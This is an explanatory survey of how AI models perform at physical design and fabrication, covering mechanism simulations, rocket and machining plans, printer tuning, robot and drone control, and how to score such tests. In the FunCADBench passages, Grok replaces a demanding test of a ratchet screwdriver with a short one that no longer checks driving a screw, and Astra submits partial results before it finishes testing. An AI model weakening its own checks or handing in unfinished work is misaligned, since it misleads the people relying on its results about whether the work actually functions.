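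Part of the problem was that the requests lacked detail. When Liu and colleagues described the functions and components they wanted, the models produced objects that had more complete parts and better joints, and that worked better. This suggests that the models contained information about how the objects work that they had not used in response to the simpler requests. A person who can write such a description will therefore get better designs from a model than someone who can only name the object.

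*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding test of function. Its benchmark, FunCADBench, has 46 families of mechanisms, including clamps, locks, counters and alarm clocks, and a design passes only if it does its whole job in a physics simulation. The simulation has to suit the design, because one alarm clock may need a weight raised and another a spring wound, and both are acceptable if the alarm goes off at the right time. The team fixed the required behaviour in advance and had a second agent work out which handle to turn, what load to apply and what to measure on each design.

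GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 each had one attempt of up to three hours at each of 46 tasks. Thirty-four of the tasks were solved by at least one model. Fable solved the most, but only five of the 15 most complex ones. Astra solved 22 and Grok 19, a difference that could be chance, since the standard error on a score of 22 out of 46 is more than three tasks. Grok solved 36 when it had up to eight attempts and records of its earlier ones.

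The help an agent received with testing made a much larger difference.

| What the agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements, with any tests it chose to write | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| The requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| The full set of tests, reporting only pass or fail | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| The full set of tests, reporting what went wrong | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |
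| The same detailed tests, but no pictures during design | 20 of 46 | 18 of 46 |

Astra's score of zero overstates the value of detailed reports, because in that setting Astra sometimes submitted partial results before it had finished testing. Grok's drop from 19 to eight is better evidence of their value. More surprisingly, scores were nearly the same with and without pictures. Agents in this test got most of their information from CAD programs and simulations, so the rendering step may contribute less than the measuring step, at least for mechanisms.

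When agents had only a simulator, they often tested parts of a job but not the whole job. Astra ran the timekeeping mechanism of an alarm clock for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting the alarm, letting it trigger and stopping it while the clock kept time. In the design it delivered, the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever. Grok had trouble with a demanding test of a ratchet screwdriver and replaced it with a short test that no longer checked whether the tool could drive a screw.

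Detailed feedback helped the models repair some of their designs. Fable's gripper could grasp an object once but left it tipped over, so the second grasp applied no force, when at least 10 newtons were required. After Fable widened the contact pads and the support for the object, the second grasp reached 14.4 newtons. Grok's spring latch let a door open but didn't catch again when the door closed, and it passed 13 of 15 functional checks. After Grok reshaped the latch's sloped end and added a shoulder, it passed all 15. One more revision removed an overlap between the latch and the faceplate.

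Function is harder than structure for three reasons. A mechanism has to meet many conditions together, and if each of 15 checks had an independent 95% chance of passing, all 15 would pass only 46% of the time. The conditions also depend on what happened before, as the gripper's second grasp did, whereas an evaluator can judge a static shape from one picture or one geometric check. Finally, small errors matter more. All four models did worst on contact-heavy tasks, where parts have to slide, lock and release. A gap of a few tenths of a millimetre can decide whether they do, but would be almost invisible in a picture of the same mechanism.

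### RocketSmith and its printed rockets

Pak and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built RocketSmith and flew rockets designed with it. RocketSmith is an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that designs hobby rockets with 3D-printable parts. Existing programs did most of the numerical work. One simulated the flight and calculated stability, another generated the CAD files, and a third prepared the parts for printing and estimated their weight. The language model chose which program to run and passed the results along, and the weight estimates went back into the flight simulation before printing.

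The team chose this division of labour partly because of RocketBench, an earlier test in which language models adjusted rocket designs themselves. Those models started with good engineering intuition, but their designs stopped improving before they reached the level of human experts, because the models struggled to turn simulation results into useful changes. The FunCADBench repairs suggest that newer models can sometimes do this when the feedback identifies the failure precisely. It still makes sense to leave the arithmetic to a program, because its calculations are easier to check and repeat.

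People printed and assembled four rockets, inspected them for flight readiness and launched them at an organised event. All four flew stably, and the team recovered two in reusable condition. Altitude data showed that one flight reached 80% of the height the software had predicted. Pak and colleagues treat this as agreement between simulation and experiment, although a 20% shortfall would matter in many engineering projects.

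The result is good evidence that an agent can coordinate specialist software well enough to produce working physical parts, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do. Several members of the team belong to a rocketry association, people guided some of the design work, and the rockets used commercial motors that hobbyists need certification to buy. The team also did not compare RocketSmith with the same people designing rockets in their usual way. Chandrasekhar and colleagues, whose library includes RocketSmith, likewise leave a controlled comparison of agents with and without these tools to future work.

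### What a simulated mechanism leaves out

Chandrasekhar and colleagues warn that tools with the same assumptions can agree without being physically right. In one of their case studies, a rocket tool's predicted heights came within 4% of stored results from an established flight simulator, but the real flight fell 20% short of the prediction.

FunCADBench's simulator treats parts as rigid bodies. It also lets an agent replace some interactions with simpler ones, so two gears can turn together at the right ratio without the software calculating the contact between their teeth. This saves a lot of computing time, but gears with badly shaped teeth could pass the simulated test and fail when printed.

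Real materials also vary in strength. A printed clip tends to break more easily when the force pulls its layers apart, and two rolls of the same plastic can differ. Wear appears only with use. Fable's gripper passed two cycles of grasping and releasing, but that is too few to predict whether it would work on the thousandth, when the pads may be smooth and the joints loose. The jar lid could fit well on the first day and slip off a year later.

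Fit and assembly add further errors. A simulated mechanism starts with every part in place, but a person has to assemble the real one, perhaps by bending a clip or reaching a screw behind a wheel. If a shaft goes in slightly crooked, parts that slid freely in simulation can jam. Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled several of their mechanisms, including a two-digit counter, a gravity timer and a machine that lifts cups out of the way to reach one behind them. They present these as examples of what is possible and report no success rate for the printed versions. They suggest using measurements from prototypes to correct the simulator's values for properties such as friction, then repeating each test across the range of conditions that real parts are likely to face.

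## Planning the machining and running the machines

Slicing software does most of the planning for a 3D-printed jar lid. To cut the same lid from solid metal, a machinist has to plan each operation, then set up and run the machine. Language models can now plan the machining of some simple parts, though they still make errors that would ruin many of them. The models run machines best when other software handles the fast or precise movements.

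### What a machinist has to decide

A brass peg for a coat rack might be 60 mm long and 10 mm thick, with a thread at one end, a flat beside the thread, and a small hole across the other end. A lathe spins a bar against a stationary cutting tool, so it can make the round surface and the thread. The flat and the hole need a mill, which spins the cutter while the peg stays still.

The order of operations matters because each cut changes what the machinist can do next. On the lathe, the machinist squares off the end of the bar, removes most of the unwanted metal in rough passes and takes a light finishing pass to reach the exact diameter. The machinist then cuts the thread and parts off the peg (slices it from the bar). Any turning left undone is awkward afterwards because there is much less metal to grip.

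Workholding is the choice of where and how to grip the part. A tool can't cut a surface that the clamp covers, so the machinist can't drill the hole in the peg while that end is clamped. The machinist can grip the peg a second time, but its original position is lost when it is moved, so the next cut has to be measured from a surface that is already accurate. Tool access is a similar problem, because a drill can be the right size for the hole but its holder can still hit something nearby.

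Rigidity is harder to see. If a peg sticks out of the lathe by a length *L* and the tool pushes sideways on its free end with a force *F*, the end moves by

δ = *FL*³/(3*EI*), where *I* = π*d*⁴/64.

Here *d* is the diameter and *E* is the stiffness of the material, about 100 gigapascals for brass. A push of 50 newtons moves the end of the peg by about 0.07 mm. The tool then removes too little metal and leaves the peg about 0.15 mm too thick, which is outside a typical tolerance of 0.13 mm. A peg half as thick would bend 16 times as far. Thin parts also chatter, which means they vibrate against the tool, and this leaves a rippled surface.

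Factories check much of this before cutting anything. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice. Engineers generate the tool paths and test them in simulation software, choose speeds and other settings from experiments, rules of thumb and shop-floor experience, and measure a limited set of features after machining. A small change of machine, tool, material or clamp can make the old settings useless, and the engineers then have to return to trial and error.

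### Karvonen's brass part

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), by Adam Karvonen, describes a test of whether models could plan this kind of work. Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for aerospace companies, gave the models a picture of a small brass part and some dimensions, and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a CNC mill and a CNC lathe. Most machinists in a prototype shop would consider the job routine.

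Most of the models failed to describe the part well enough for their plans to be worth judging. Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1-Pro never gave a reasonable description. They missed the flats and the holes, or added a nonexistent hole along the part's length. Many of these models had matched some human experts on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, so a good score there did not mean that a model could read a picture of a machined part.

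Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better and identified most of the main features in about a quarter of its attempts. It always missed the rounded corners of the flats, which machinists look for because the radius determines which cutter fits.

Once the vision problem was partly solved, Karvonen could see that Gemini's physical reasoning was also poor. The part was more than ten times as long as it was thick, and machinists take special care once that ratio passes three. Gemini did not account for the risk of bending and chatter. When Karvonen asked about chatter directly, it suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the part. That is standard advice for long parts, but the pressure can bow a thin brass rod.

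Gemini's most common milling plan was impossible. The plan was to grip one end of the part in a collet block, a holder that fits into the mill's vise, machine the features at the other end, and then turn the block 90 degrees to drill a hole through the end it was still gripping. Gemini also often chose a spot drill (the short drill that marks where a hole will start) that would probably have hit a nearby shoulder before its tip was properly centred.

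Karvonen's solution to the rigidity problem goes against the usual advice to take many light passes. The machinist starts with a much thicker bar and cuts to the final diameter in one deep pass, so thick metal always supports the point where the tool is cutting. Karvonen's example is a ¾-inch bar for a 3/16-inch part. The bar is four times as thick as the part and, by the formula above, 256 times as stiff. Mentors teach this trick, but Gemini never suggested it. Karvonen compares the model to "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge but doesn't know what they're talking about".

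### Why physical work might lag behind

Karvonen expects a period in which AI automates much office work while skilled physical jobs stay largely as they are, mainly because there is little data on how the physical work is done. Programmers' code and its revision history record their work in detail, but a machinist who sets up a part leaves no record except the part itself. Writing down every consideration would take the machinist far longer than showing an apprentice.

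Training by trial and error is also difficult. A program can be run millions of times and scored automatically, but a badly made part may not fail for years. Mistakes cost money too. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning and says a single error can cost hundreds of thousands.

Karvonen is unsure how long the gap will last but gives reasons it might close quickly. Automated AI researchers might find ways to learn from much less data, and developers could train models on simulated machining, since existing software accurately simulates most CNC operations. Simulation seems especially relevant to the errors in the brass-part test. A collision check would immediately catch a drill path that runs through the collet block, but it would help less with another of Gemini's mistakes, which was to let the finished part drop freely from the lathe and risk damaging its delicate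 threads.

The test was small. Karvonen used one part, graded the plans personally and gave the models no simulator to try them in. The results show that the models of early 2025 made basic mistakes on a routine job, but they don't show how often the models would fail across a workshop's normal range of parts.

### Amodo's lathe test

A later test used more systematic scoring. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy describes a weekend project by a mechanical engineer who co-founded Amodo. The models included Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so this test came at least ten months after the earlier one.

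For each of the two questions, the model was given an engineering drawing of a part to make on a lathe. It had to list the machining operations in a fixed format, with the tool and the start and end positions for each cut. A program then compared the list with a mark scheme of about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. These might include whether the rough passes came before the finishing pass and whether the final diameter was within tolerance. The score was the percentage of checks passed.

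A plan generally needed a score of 100% to guarantee a good part. On a question with 40 checks, 95% means two failures, and Andy found that at least one of the failures around this score was usually serious enough to break the plan. Some failures were harmless, such as choosing a type of chuck that works but takes longer to set up.

Models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part, but none did for the harder one. There, they often failed to give an answer the program could score, apparently because they got lost in long chains of reasoning. Opus 4.6 was particularly prone to this.

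The details are more encouraging than that result. Models usually put the operations in the right order, and they removed the tailstock before parting off, which keeps the part from getting trapped. As a test, Andy also offered a bar that was just big enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting off the part. Every model avoided that bar every time. Gemini also flagged an oddly labelled feature for the designer to review while still planning the part as drawn.

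Many of the errors were omissions or failures to plan ahead. A model might leave out the tailstock, or not reset the machine's position readout after cutting the end of the bar, even though it had done both correctly in other plans. Most models also usually failed to turn a little extra length for the parting cut. One omission could cause a plan to fail several later checks, so Andy expects scores to jump once models apply these skills consistently.

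Asking the models to review their own plans didn't improve their scores, whether Andy gave them no guidance, a sentence of guidance or 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. A model reviewing its own plan has only that plan to reread, while the agents in FunCADBench got new information from detailed simulator reports.

### What changed between the two tests

Models seem to have improved most at reading the part. In Karvonen's test, most models could not describe the object. In Andy's, they got the dimensions right most of the time, though they sometimes mixed up a 12 mm and an 8 mm diameter. Part of the difference may come from the drawings, which label their dimensions and follow standard conventions.

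AI models are still uneven at reading technical diagrams. *Enginuity* (2026) tested models on 494 figures from US military service manuals. The best model located 87% of the labelled components and the worst 61%. On questions that required reasoning about a diagram, the models scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. Their written descriptions also scored very poorly, partly because the scoring counted words shared with a reference description and so penalised correct descriptions that were worded differently.

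There is less evidence that models' spatial reasoning has improved. Models chose sensible workholding in Andy's test, but every operation took place on a lathe. The collet-block mistake arose when the part moved to a mill and the model had to work out which surfaces the clamp was covering. Andy's questions never required that, so a model could do well on them and still fail on the brass part. Both tests also graded written plans, which can fail during machining even if they pass grading.

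### Leaving the calculations to other software

Some researchers try to avoid these errors by not relying on the language model for numbers. Hoang and colleagues built a system with four agents. One interprets the engineer's question and assigns the work. Another does the quantitative analysis but can get figures only by running fixed programs. A third looks up machining knowledge in a database. The fourth, a critic, checks whether the proposal is physically plausible, stays within safety limits and gives a source for every number. A person then approves or rejects the proposal.

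Hoang and colleagues tested the system on data from 16 titanium blades. On tasks that required running one or more programs, its success rate was up to 87.5 percentage points higher than that of a single model with the same programs. In simulation, its proposed corrections reduced the predicted surface error roughly tenfold over most of the blade, to about 0.001 inches. Nobody had yet machined a blade with the corrections.

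*LLM-ADAM* (2026) applies the same idea to checking G-code, the list of commands that a printer or CNC machine follows. To find a faulty setting, a model has to read a long program, pick out the relevant values, know the allowed range, compare the numbers and decide whether a deviation matters. The system splits these jobs into separate stages so one model does not have to do them all at once. For 3D printing with a robot arm, *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (2026) likewise limits the language model to coordination and takes the numbers from specialised tools.

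### How a model controls a machine

A language model produces text, so it needs software to connect it to the machine. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard specifies how that software should behave, and Forlini reports that the standard works with any language model, including open ones.

The standard is built around a driver, a program that translates simple commands into instructions for a particular device. A "read" command returns a measurement, and a "write" command changes a setting. For example, the driver for a small oven that dries printer plastic could let an agent read the temperature and set it to anything up to 70 °C. If the agent tried to set it to 200 °C to dry the plastic faster, the driver would reject the command.

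This is safer than putting the limit in the prompt, because it works even if the model loses track of the limit or doesn't follow it. But it only covers hazards that someone anticipated. A temperature limit would not stop the agent from heating the oven while someone's hand was inside.

The agent also needs facts missing from the device's code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The owner can type these in plain language or answer an agent's questions about the equipment. Anthropic says the driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device measures, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a manufacturer could use the file to restrict the speeds and angles of a heavy arm.

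In an example from Anthropic, Claude learned to align a laser. It adjusted the laser, looked through a camera to see where the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood how its adjustments affected the beam. It then wrote a script that performs the whole alignment with a single command. The script runs without the model reasoning at each step, so it can run much faster and will follow the same procedure every time.

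Some early users report large benefits. The quantum-computing company QuEra had an agent develop a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of laboratory experiment about three times as fast, using an agent to coordinate equipment across three computers with incompatible software. Anthropic selected these partners' accounts of their own projects for its announcement, so they do not show how often such projects fail.

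### A printer that an agent tunes batch by batch

*AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes one machine in more detail. Peter Pak, who also led the work on RocketSmith, and two colleagues connected Claude Fable to a printer that uses a laser to fuse thin layers of nylon powder. If the powder gets too little heat, the grains barely join and the part is weak. Settings that work on one printer often fail on another, so each new powder normally takes several rounds of printing and testing.

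The agent could look up a material's data sheet, earlier builds and test results. It could also print a grid of 25 small patches, each with different settings, to find a starting point. Other tools let it choose settings for a full build and adjust the temperature or laser energy while the printer was running.

In each round, the agent reviewed the earlier test results and proposed new settings, and a person could read its reasons on a screen before starting the build. The printer made a batch of standard test bars, which cooled overnight. Someone then dug the bars out of the powder and put them in a machine that stretched or bent them and recorded the forces.

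Four rounds with a nylon powder named PA11 Onyx gave these results. The figures are for the best bar in each batch.

| Batch | Stiffness when stretched (MPa) | Tensile strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 934 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 827 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 1,323 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 1,571 | 36.3 |
| Manufacturer's figure | 1,680 | 55.0 |

The first batch warped badly, and only three bars were fit for testing. For the second, the agent reduced the laser's energy and its overlap setting, and the stiffness fell. The agent restored the overlap for the third batch, and the bars improved greatly. They improved again in the fourth, when it raised the energy and heat slightly.

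The final stiffness reached 94% of the manufacturer's published figure, but strength reached only 66%, so Pak and colleagues' description of the properties as comparable to the manufacturer's is fair only for stiffness. The powder is meant for printing in a nitrogen-rich chamber, so changing the settings alone may not close the gap. The agent did better with a blend of two other nylon powders, raising the strength from 14.4 to 44.4 MPa over three batches. The data sheets for the two ingredients list strengths of 38 and 47 MPa.

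People had earlier spent 15 batches tuning the printer by hand for a different powder. They also used those batches to calibrate the new machine, and the agent had the results to learn from, so the batch counts don't show that the agent was four or five times as efficient. A fair comparison would give an experienced operator and the agent the same unfamiliar powder and the same records.

Agents can also correct a print in progress. *LLM-3D Print* (2024) describes an earlier system for printers that lay down melted plastic. A camera took a picture after each layer or segment, and a language model checked it for faults such as warping or stray strings of plastic. The model then read the relevant settings from the printer and changed them before printing continued. This gives feedback much sooner than a strength test, but the system can only respond to faults visible from above.

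### Furniture from ready-made parts

Assembly is a further step, in which a robot has to pick up parts and put them in the right places. In *Text to Robotic Assembly of Multi Component Objects using 3D Generative AI*, Kyaw, Gupta and colleagues from MIT, Google DeepMind and Autodesk describe how a request such as "I want a chair" becomes an object. They made assembly easier by using only two kinds of part, a structural block for the frame and a flat panel for surfaces such as seats.

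An Autodesk model generates the 3D shape of a chair, and software divides it into blocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then identifies from a picture which parts of the chair need panels, in this case the seat and backrest. The software numbers the faces of the shape, leaving out some the robot might not be able to reach, and Gemini picks the numbers that match the seat and backrest. The result is a list of parts with their positions and angles, sorted from the bottom up. A robot arm works through the list, fetching blocks from a conveyor belt and panels from a stack.

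To test the panel placement, Kyaw and colleagues showed 32 people designs for five objects. Participants accepted 90.6% of Gemini's placements, 59.4% of those from a simple rule that put panels on every surface facing upwards, and 2.5% of random ones. Every participant accepted both Gemini's and the rule's designs for a table and a shelf, but the rule did badly on the chair because a backrest doesn't face upwards.

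These percentages measure whether people liked where the panels went, not whether the furniture was strong or how reliably the robot could build it. The team had the arm assemble some of the designs, but a fixed program controlled its movements, not Gemini. The program lifts each part, carries it to the listed position and lets go. The published version doesn't check that the part ended up in the right place, so a block that slipped could spoil everything above it.

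### Controlling a robot directly

A language model would be more useful in a workshop if it could handle objects that nobody had prepared for it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do this with different degrees of help. At the lowest level, a model chose each force or movement. At higher levels, it could write a program to control the robot, train a new controller, or give instructions to a policy, a neural network already trained to move the robot.

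Direct control is difficult partly because models respond too slowly. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but a model answering without extended reasoning takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. The team therefore paused the simulation while the model generated each command. Even with these pauses, no model could make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor.

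A robot arm on a fixed base is an easier case because it will not fall over while the model is computing its next movement. It is also closer to what a workshop would use. Berman and colleagues gave models simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose every movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Newer models were generally better at reaching and gripping objects but still rarely finished a task.

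Success rates rose substantially when MolmoAct, a trained policy, proposed movements that the language model could accept, change or replace. On familiar tasks, though, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models, because they sometimes overruled its good suggestions. The language models helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, completed a significant share of those.

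The team also gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to see what was at a given point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Full depth maps of the scene had little effect, perhaps because they contained more information than the models could use.

Berman and colleagues found that models improved most steadily from one generation to the next when they worked through high-level controls. Models also improved at direct control, but some new ones were no better at it than the ones they replaced. The steady progress with high-level controls matters for workshops because many commercial robots already have controllers for basic movements. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, which covers drone tests, repeats a forecast from Anthropic's earlier Project Fetch that models will soon use off-the-shelf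 robots almost as easily as coding agents use software.

Trials with a real four-legged robot give some reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, classed it as safely to the left, and steered the robot straight into it, dragging the bin a couple of metres. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors. The tests came before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

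### The work that still needs hands

People did most of the handling in these projects. Pak's printer came as a kit that took several months to assemble. Someone had to fill it with powder before each build, and one batch ended early because the powder ran out. People also removed and cleaned the test bars and loaded them into the testing machine. In a machine shop, someone would have to mount the right tools, clamp the bar, clear away the metal shavings and turn the part over for the next operation.

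Some of this work is easy to automate in a factory that makes the same part thousands of times, but much harder in a workshop where every job is different. Andy suspects that even a model with perfect machining plans, connected to a machine that loads its own tools and metal, would run into many unforeseen problems. Older equipment often has no programming interface, so a person has to press the buttons.

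People are also still better at recognising physical faults. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Claude to run a test on protein samples, foam in the samples caused errors. Claude treated the errors as software bugs until the researchers steered it towards the physical cause. A machinist might likewise hear chatter or feel a rough edge that no sensor measures.

Someone who wants a metal part can order it from a machine shop instead of making it themselves, much as a manufacturer made Svensson's boards. The shop's staff can correct a poor plan or choose a better way to hold the part, so a customer with a good design may not need a model that can plan the machining.

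## How a fabrication test is scored and what a success shows

A machine shop can turn a flawed design into a good part by correcting the drawing without mentioning it. To know what the model contributed, a tester therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a success, then record everything that people added.

### Five levels of success

The greenhouse sensor could succeed at any of five levels and still fail at the next.

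| Level | What the tester checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid files | Software opens the files and finds no broken geometry or missing connections | The tracks are too thin for the factory to make |
| Manufacturable design | The factory can make the board and case from the files | The board doesn't fit into the case |
| Built object | Someone has put the sensor together | It reads two degrees too warm |
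| Working object | It meets requirements that the tester fixed beforehand | The next attempt fails |
| Result that repeats | Further attempts also succeed | It fails in conditions that nobody tested |

A product that can go on sale, which menow.fr treats as a separate question, lies beyond the top of this scale.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare even when the numbers are close. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3% on EEBench, which tests how well agents do electrical engineering, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% on PCB Gym. But PCB Gym covers only placement and routing, which EEBench treats as one step of many. Hackaday also reports a margin of 10 points either way on Astra's score, which is too wide to rank it against Claude Opus 5, which scored about the same.

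A fabrication test can be repeated by building the same design again or by asking the model for a new one. If ten more boards ordered from the same files all work, the design is sound. The model is reliable if it produces ten working designs when given the same request ten times. Even a thousand working copies of one design are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed from scratch, because it may have produced that design by luck.

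### Counting help, money and time

A tester should count each kind of human message separately and record who sent it, because a simple total would treat "continue" and a correction as equal. A beginner can measure the width of a socket, which the model may have no way of finding out, but probably can't spot a wrong regulator, because that takes diagnosis. In a stricter test, the person may send only "continue" and a fixed list of measurements, which leaves all the diagnosis to the model.

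Cost depends on what the total includes. TecnoAndroid's figures for the e-ink board come to 520 euros for the model and five assembled boards, or 104 euros each. Another five would cost only 26 euros each because the design already exists. Failed attempts raise the cost. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, a builder who keeps trying will spend *C*/*p* on average to get one success. At 520 euros an attempt and a one-in-four chance of success, that is 2,080 euros. The e-ink board's maker had already failed with earlier models, so a full total would include those attempts.

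A test should also record working time and waiting time separately. Claude spent about half an hour on Svensson's synthesizer, but the boards took a week to arrive, so a model ten times as fast would barely have shortened the total time.

Speed is hard to compare when people leave tasks unfinished, because timing only the tasks they finish makes them look faster than they are. In the second phase of Project Fetch, a test with a robot dog, Anthropic timed tasks such as connecting to the dog's camera and detecting a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.7 completed five tasks in an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds over three trials, while a team of people with Claude's help had taken 264 minutes. A team without Claude never completed all five, so Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 was 37.7 times faster than that team can't be based on times for five finished tasks.

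### From stage rates to a finished object

Suppose a project has five stages and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the stages are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance of completing the project is the product of the stage rates:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

For a project with seven stages, the figure is 48%.

A single weak stage lowers the chance of finishing far more. If one stage succeeds 30% of the time and the other four 90%, the chance of finishing is 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20%, even though the average stage score is 78%. Perfecting one of the strong stages would raise the overall chance only to 22%, while bringing the weak one up to 90% would triple it to about 59%.

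Builders can also try again. If a stage succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and a reliable test reveals when it has failed, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

A stage with a 50% success rate succeeds within three tries 87.5% of the time. The gain is much larger over a whole project. Five such stages have a 3% chance of all succeeding with one try each, but a 51% chance (0.875⁵) with three tries each. Three tries at the whole project, with no checks until the end, would give only a 9% chance. This is why quick checks along the way, such as measuring a part's bounding box before printing it, are valuable.

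The checks have to be reliable. Suppose a stage succeeds 50% of the time on each try, and its check accepts every sound result but also one faulty result in five. Within three tries, the builder gets a sound result 78% of the time. In another 16% of cases, the builder carries on with a faulty result, believing it is sound.

### When the stages are not independent

Retries help less when a model keeps making the same mistake. On FunCADBench, the test of simulated mechanisms, Grok 4.6 solved 19 of 46 tasks with one attempt each. If it had the same 41% chance of solving each task and the attempts were independent, it would solve about 45 with eight attempts each. It solved 36, even though it could learn from records of its earlier attempts. Some of the tasks were probably much harder for it than others.

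Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. A tester who gives the model a perfect schematic will measure a higher rate of correct board layouts than one who uses the model's own schematics. The product formula stays exact if each stage's success rate is measured on what the earlier stages actually produced, but tests often use error-free inputs because that is easier.

When some objects are harder to make than others, more projects can finish than the average stage success rate suggests. Suppose every project has five stages. In half the projects, each stage is certain to succeed, and in the other half, each stage succeeds 80% of the time. The average stage success rate is 90%, which would give a completion rate of 0.9⁵, or 59%, if all projects were equally hard. The actual completion rate is (1 + 0.8⁵)/2, or 66%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard projects.

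### How much three successes prove

Diode's three prototypes all worked, but a record of three out of three is compatible with a surprisingly low success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of three successes in three independent builds is *p*³. The usual 95% interval has its lower limit at the value of *p* for which that chance is 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29.

So the lower bound is about 29%. (A one-sided bound, which uses 5% instead of 2.5%, is 37%.) Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the lower bound from 29% to 69%, and raising it above 90% would take 36 successes in a row.

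Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the builds are a fair sample of the objects in question. A large sample doesn't solve that problem. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* describes a test by the company Adaptyv Bio, in which Claude designed 1,320 proteins meant to attach to particular target molecules. Laboratory measurements confirmed that 354 (26.8%) did. If the designs were 1,320 independent trials, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 2.4 points. But Claude's success rate was 80% on one target and zero on another, so the sample size for predicting its success on a new target is closer to 15, the number of targets in the count, than to 1,320.

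### Drone-Bench, a physical task in five parts

Drone-Bench (2026) shows what a tester gains by splitting up a physical task. It tests whether a model can operate hardware, in this case a drone bought off the shelf, and nobody fabricates anything. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, created it in consultation with Anthropic. The overall task is to find a particular person in an office and follow them, and the model writes the code that controls the drone. Andon Labs divided this into five sub-tasks:

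- reconstruct: turn video of the office into a map of its obstacles;
- localise: work out where the drone is on the map;
- navigate: plan a route between rooms and fly it;
- detect: find the person in the drone's video;
- follow: keep the person in view as they move.

Andon Labs' team set the baseline by working with coding agents to write a solution for each sub-task, then showing that the solutions together could do the whole job on a real drone. A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as the team's solution. Anthropic describes the team as AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so specialists could probably set a higher baseline. A drone running code that scored 100% can still fail, because the score only means that the model's code performed at least as well as the team's.

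Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. They did best at detecting and following, and worst at reconstruction and localisation. Fable 5, the strongest of the 15, beat the baseline on everything except reconstruction, where the best score was about 47% of the baseline.

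Those results come from the best of ten simulated runs. Fable 5's average run reached the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks, and Anthropic found that average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. Average and best results can differ this much because, by the retry formula, a model that reaches the baseline in only 20% of runs has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

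Whether the best run or the average matters more depends on whether the operator can tell a good run from a bad one before using the result. Someone with an accurate simulator can generate ten programs and fly only the best, so the best run is a fair guide to what they can achieve. An operator who has to test programs by flying them can expect average results and may lose several drones. Similarly, a circuit board design error that software can detect takes a few minutes to fix, while one that appears only after assembly requires another order and another week.

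When Andon Labs put Fable 5's code on a real drone, the drone detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline, but it could not get from one room to another. Errors in the reconstructed map carried over into localisation and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that Fable had marked as a doorway. Four passes out of five did not produce a drone that could do 80% of the job, because the good tracking code had little chance to run without a usable map.

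A pass-or-fail test of the whole task would have recorded only the crash. Because Anthropic scored each part separately, it could say that reconstruction was the one missing piece and that models would suddenly succeed at the whole task once they could do it. By September 2026, newer models largely could. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark and that it did better than an AI-assisted operator on all five tasks. World Journal's *危險無人機？*, which relays a story from the news site SFGATE, reports slightly weaker results, with Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 above 90%, nearly as good as code written by people. The two articles may be using different measures, such as the best run and the average run.

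### Simulated trials and physical ones

Andon Labs reproduced the sub-tasks in software so it could run them many times, and much faster than with a real drone, but the software versions are less realistic. Anthropic lists slow flight, a single floor plan, a small number of people and no outdoor tests among the experiment's limits.

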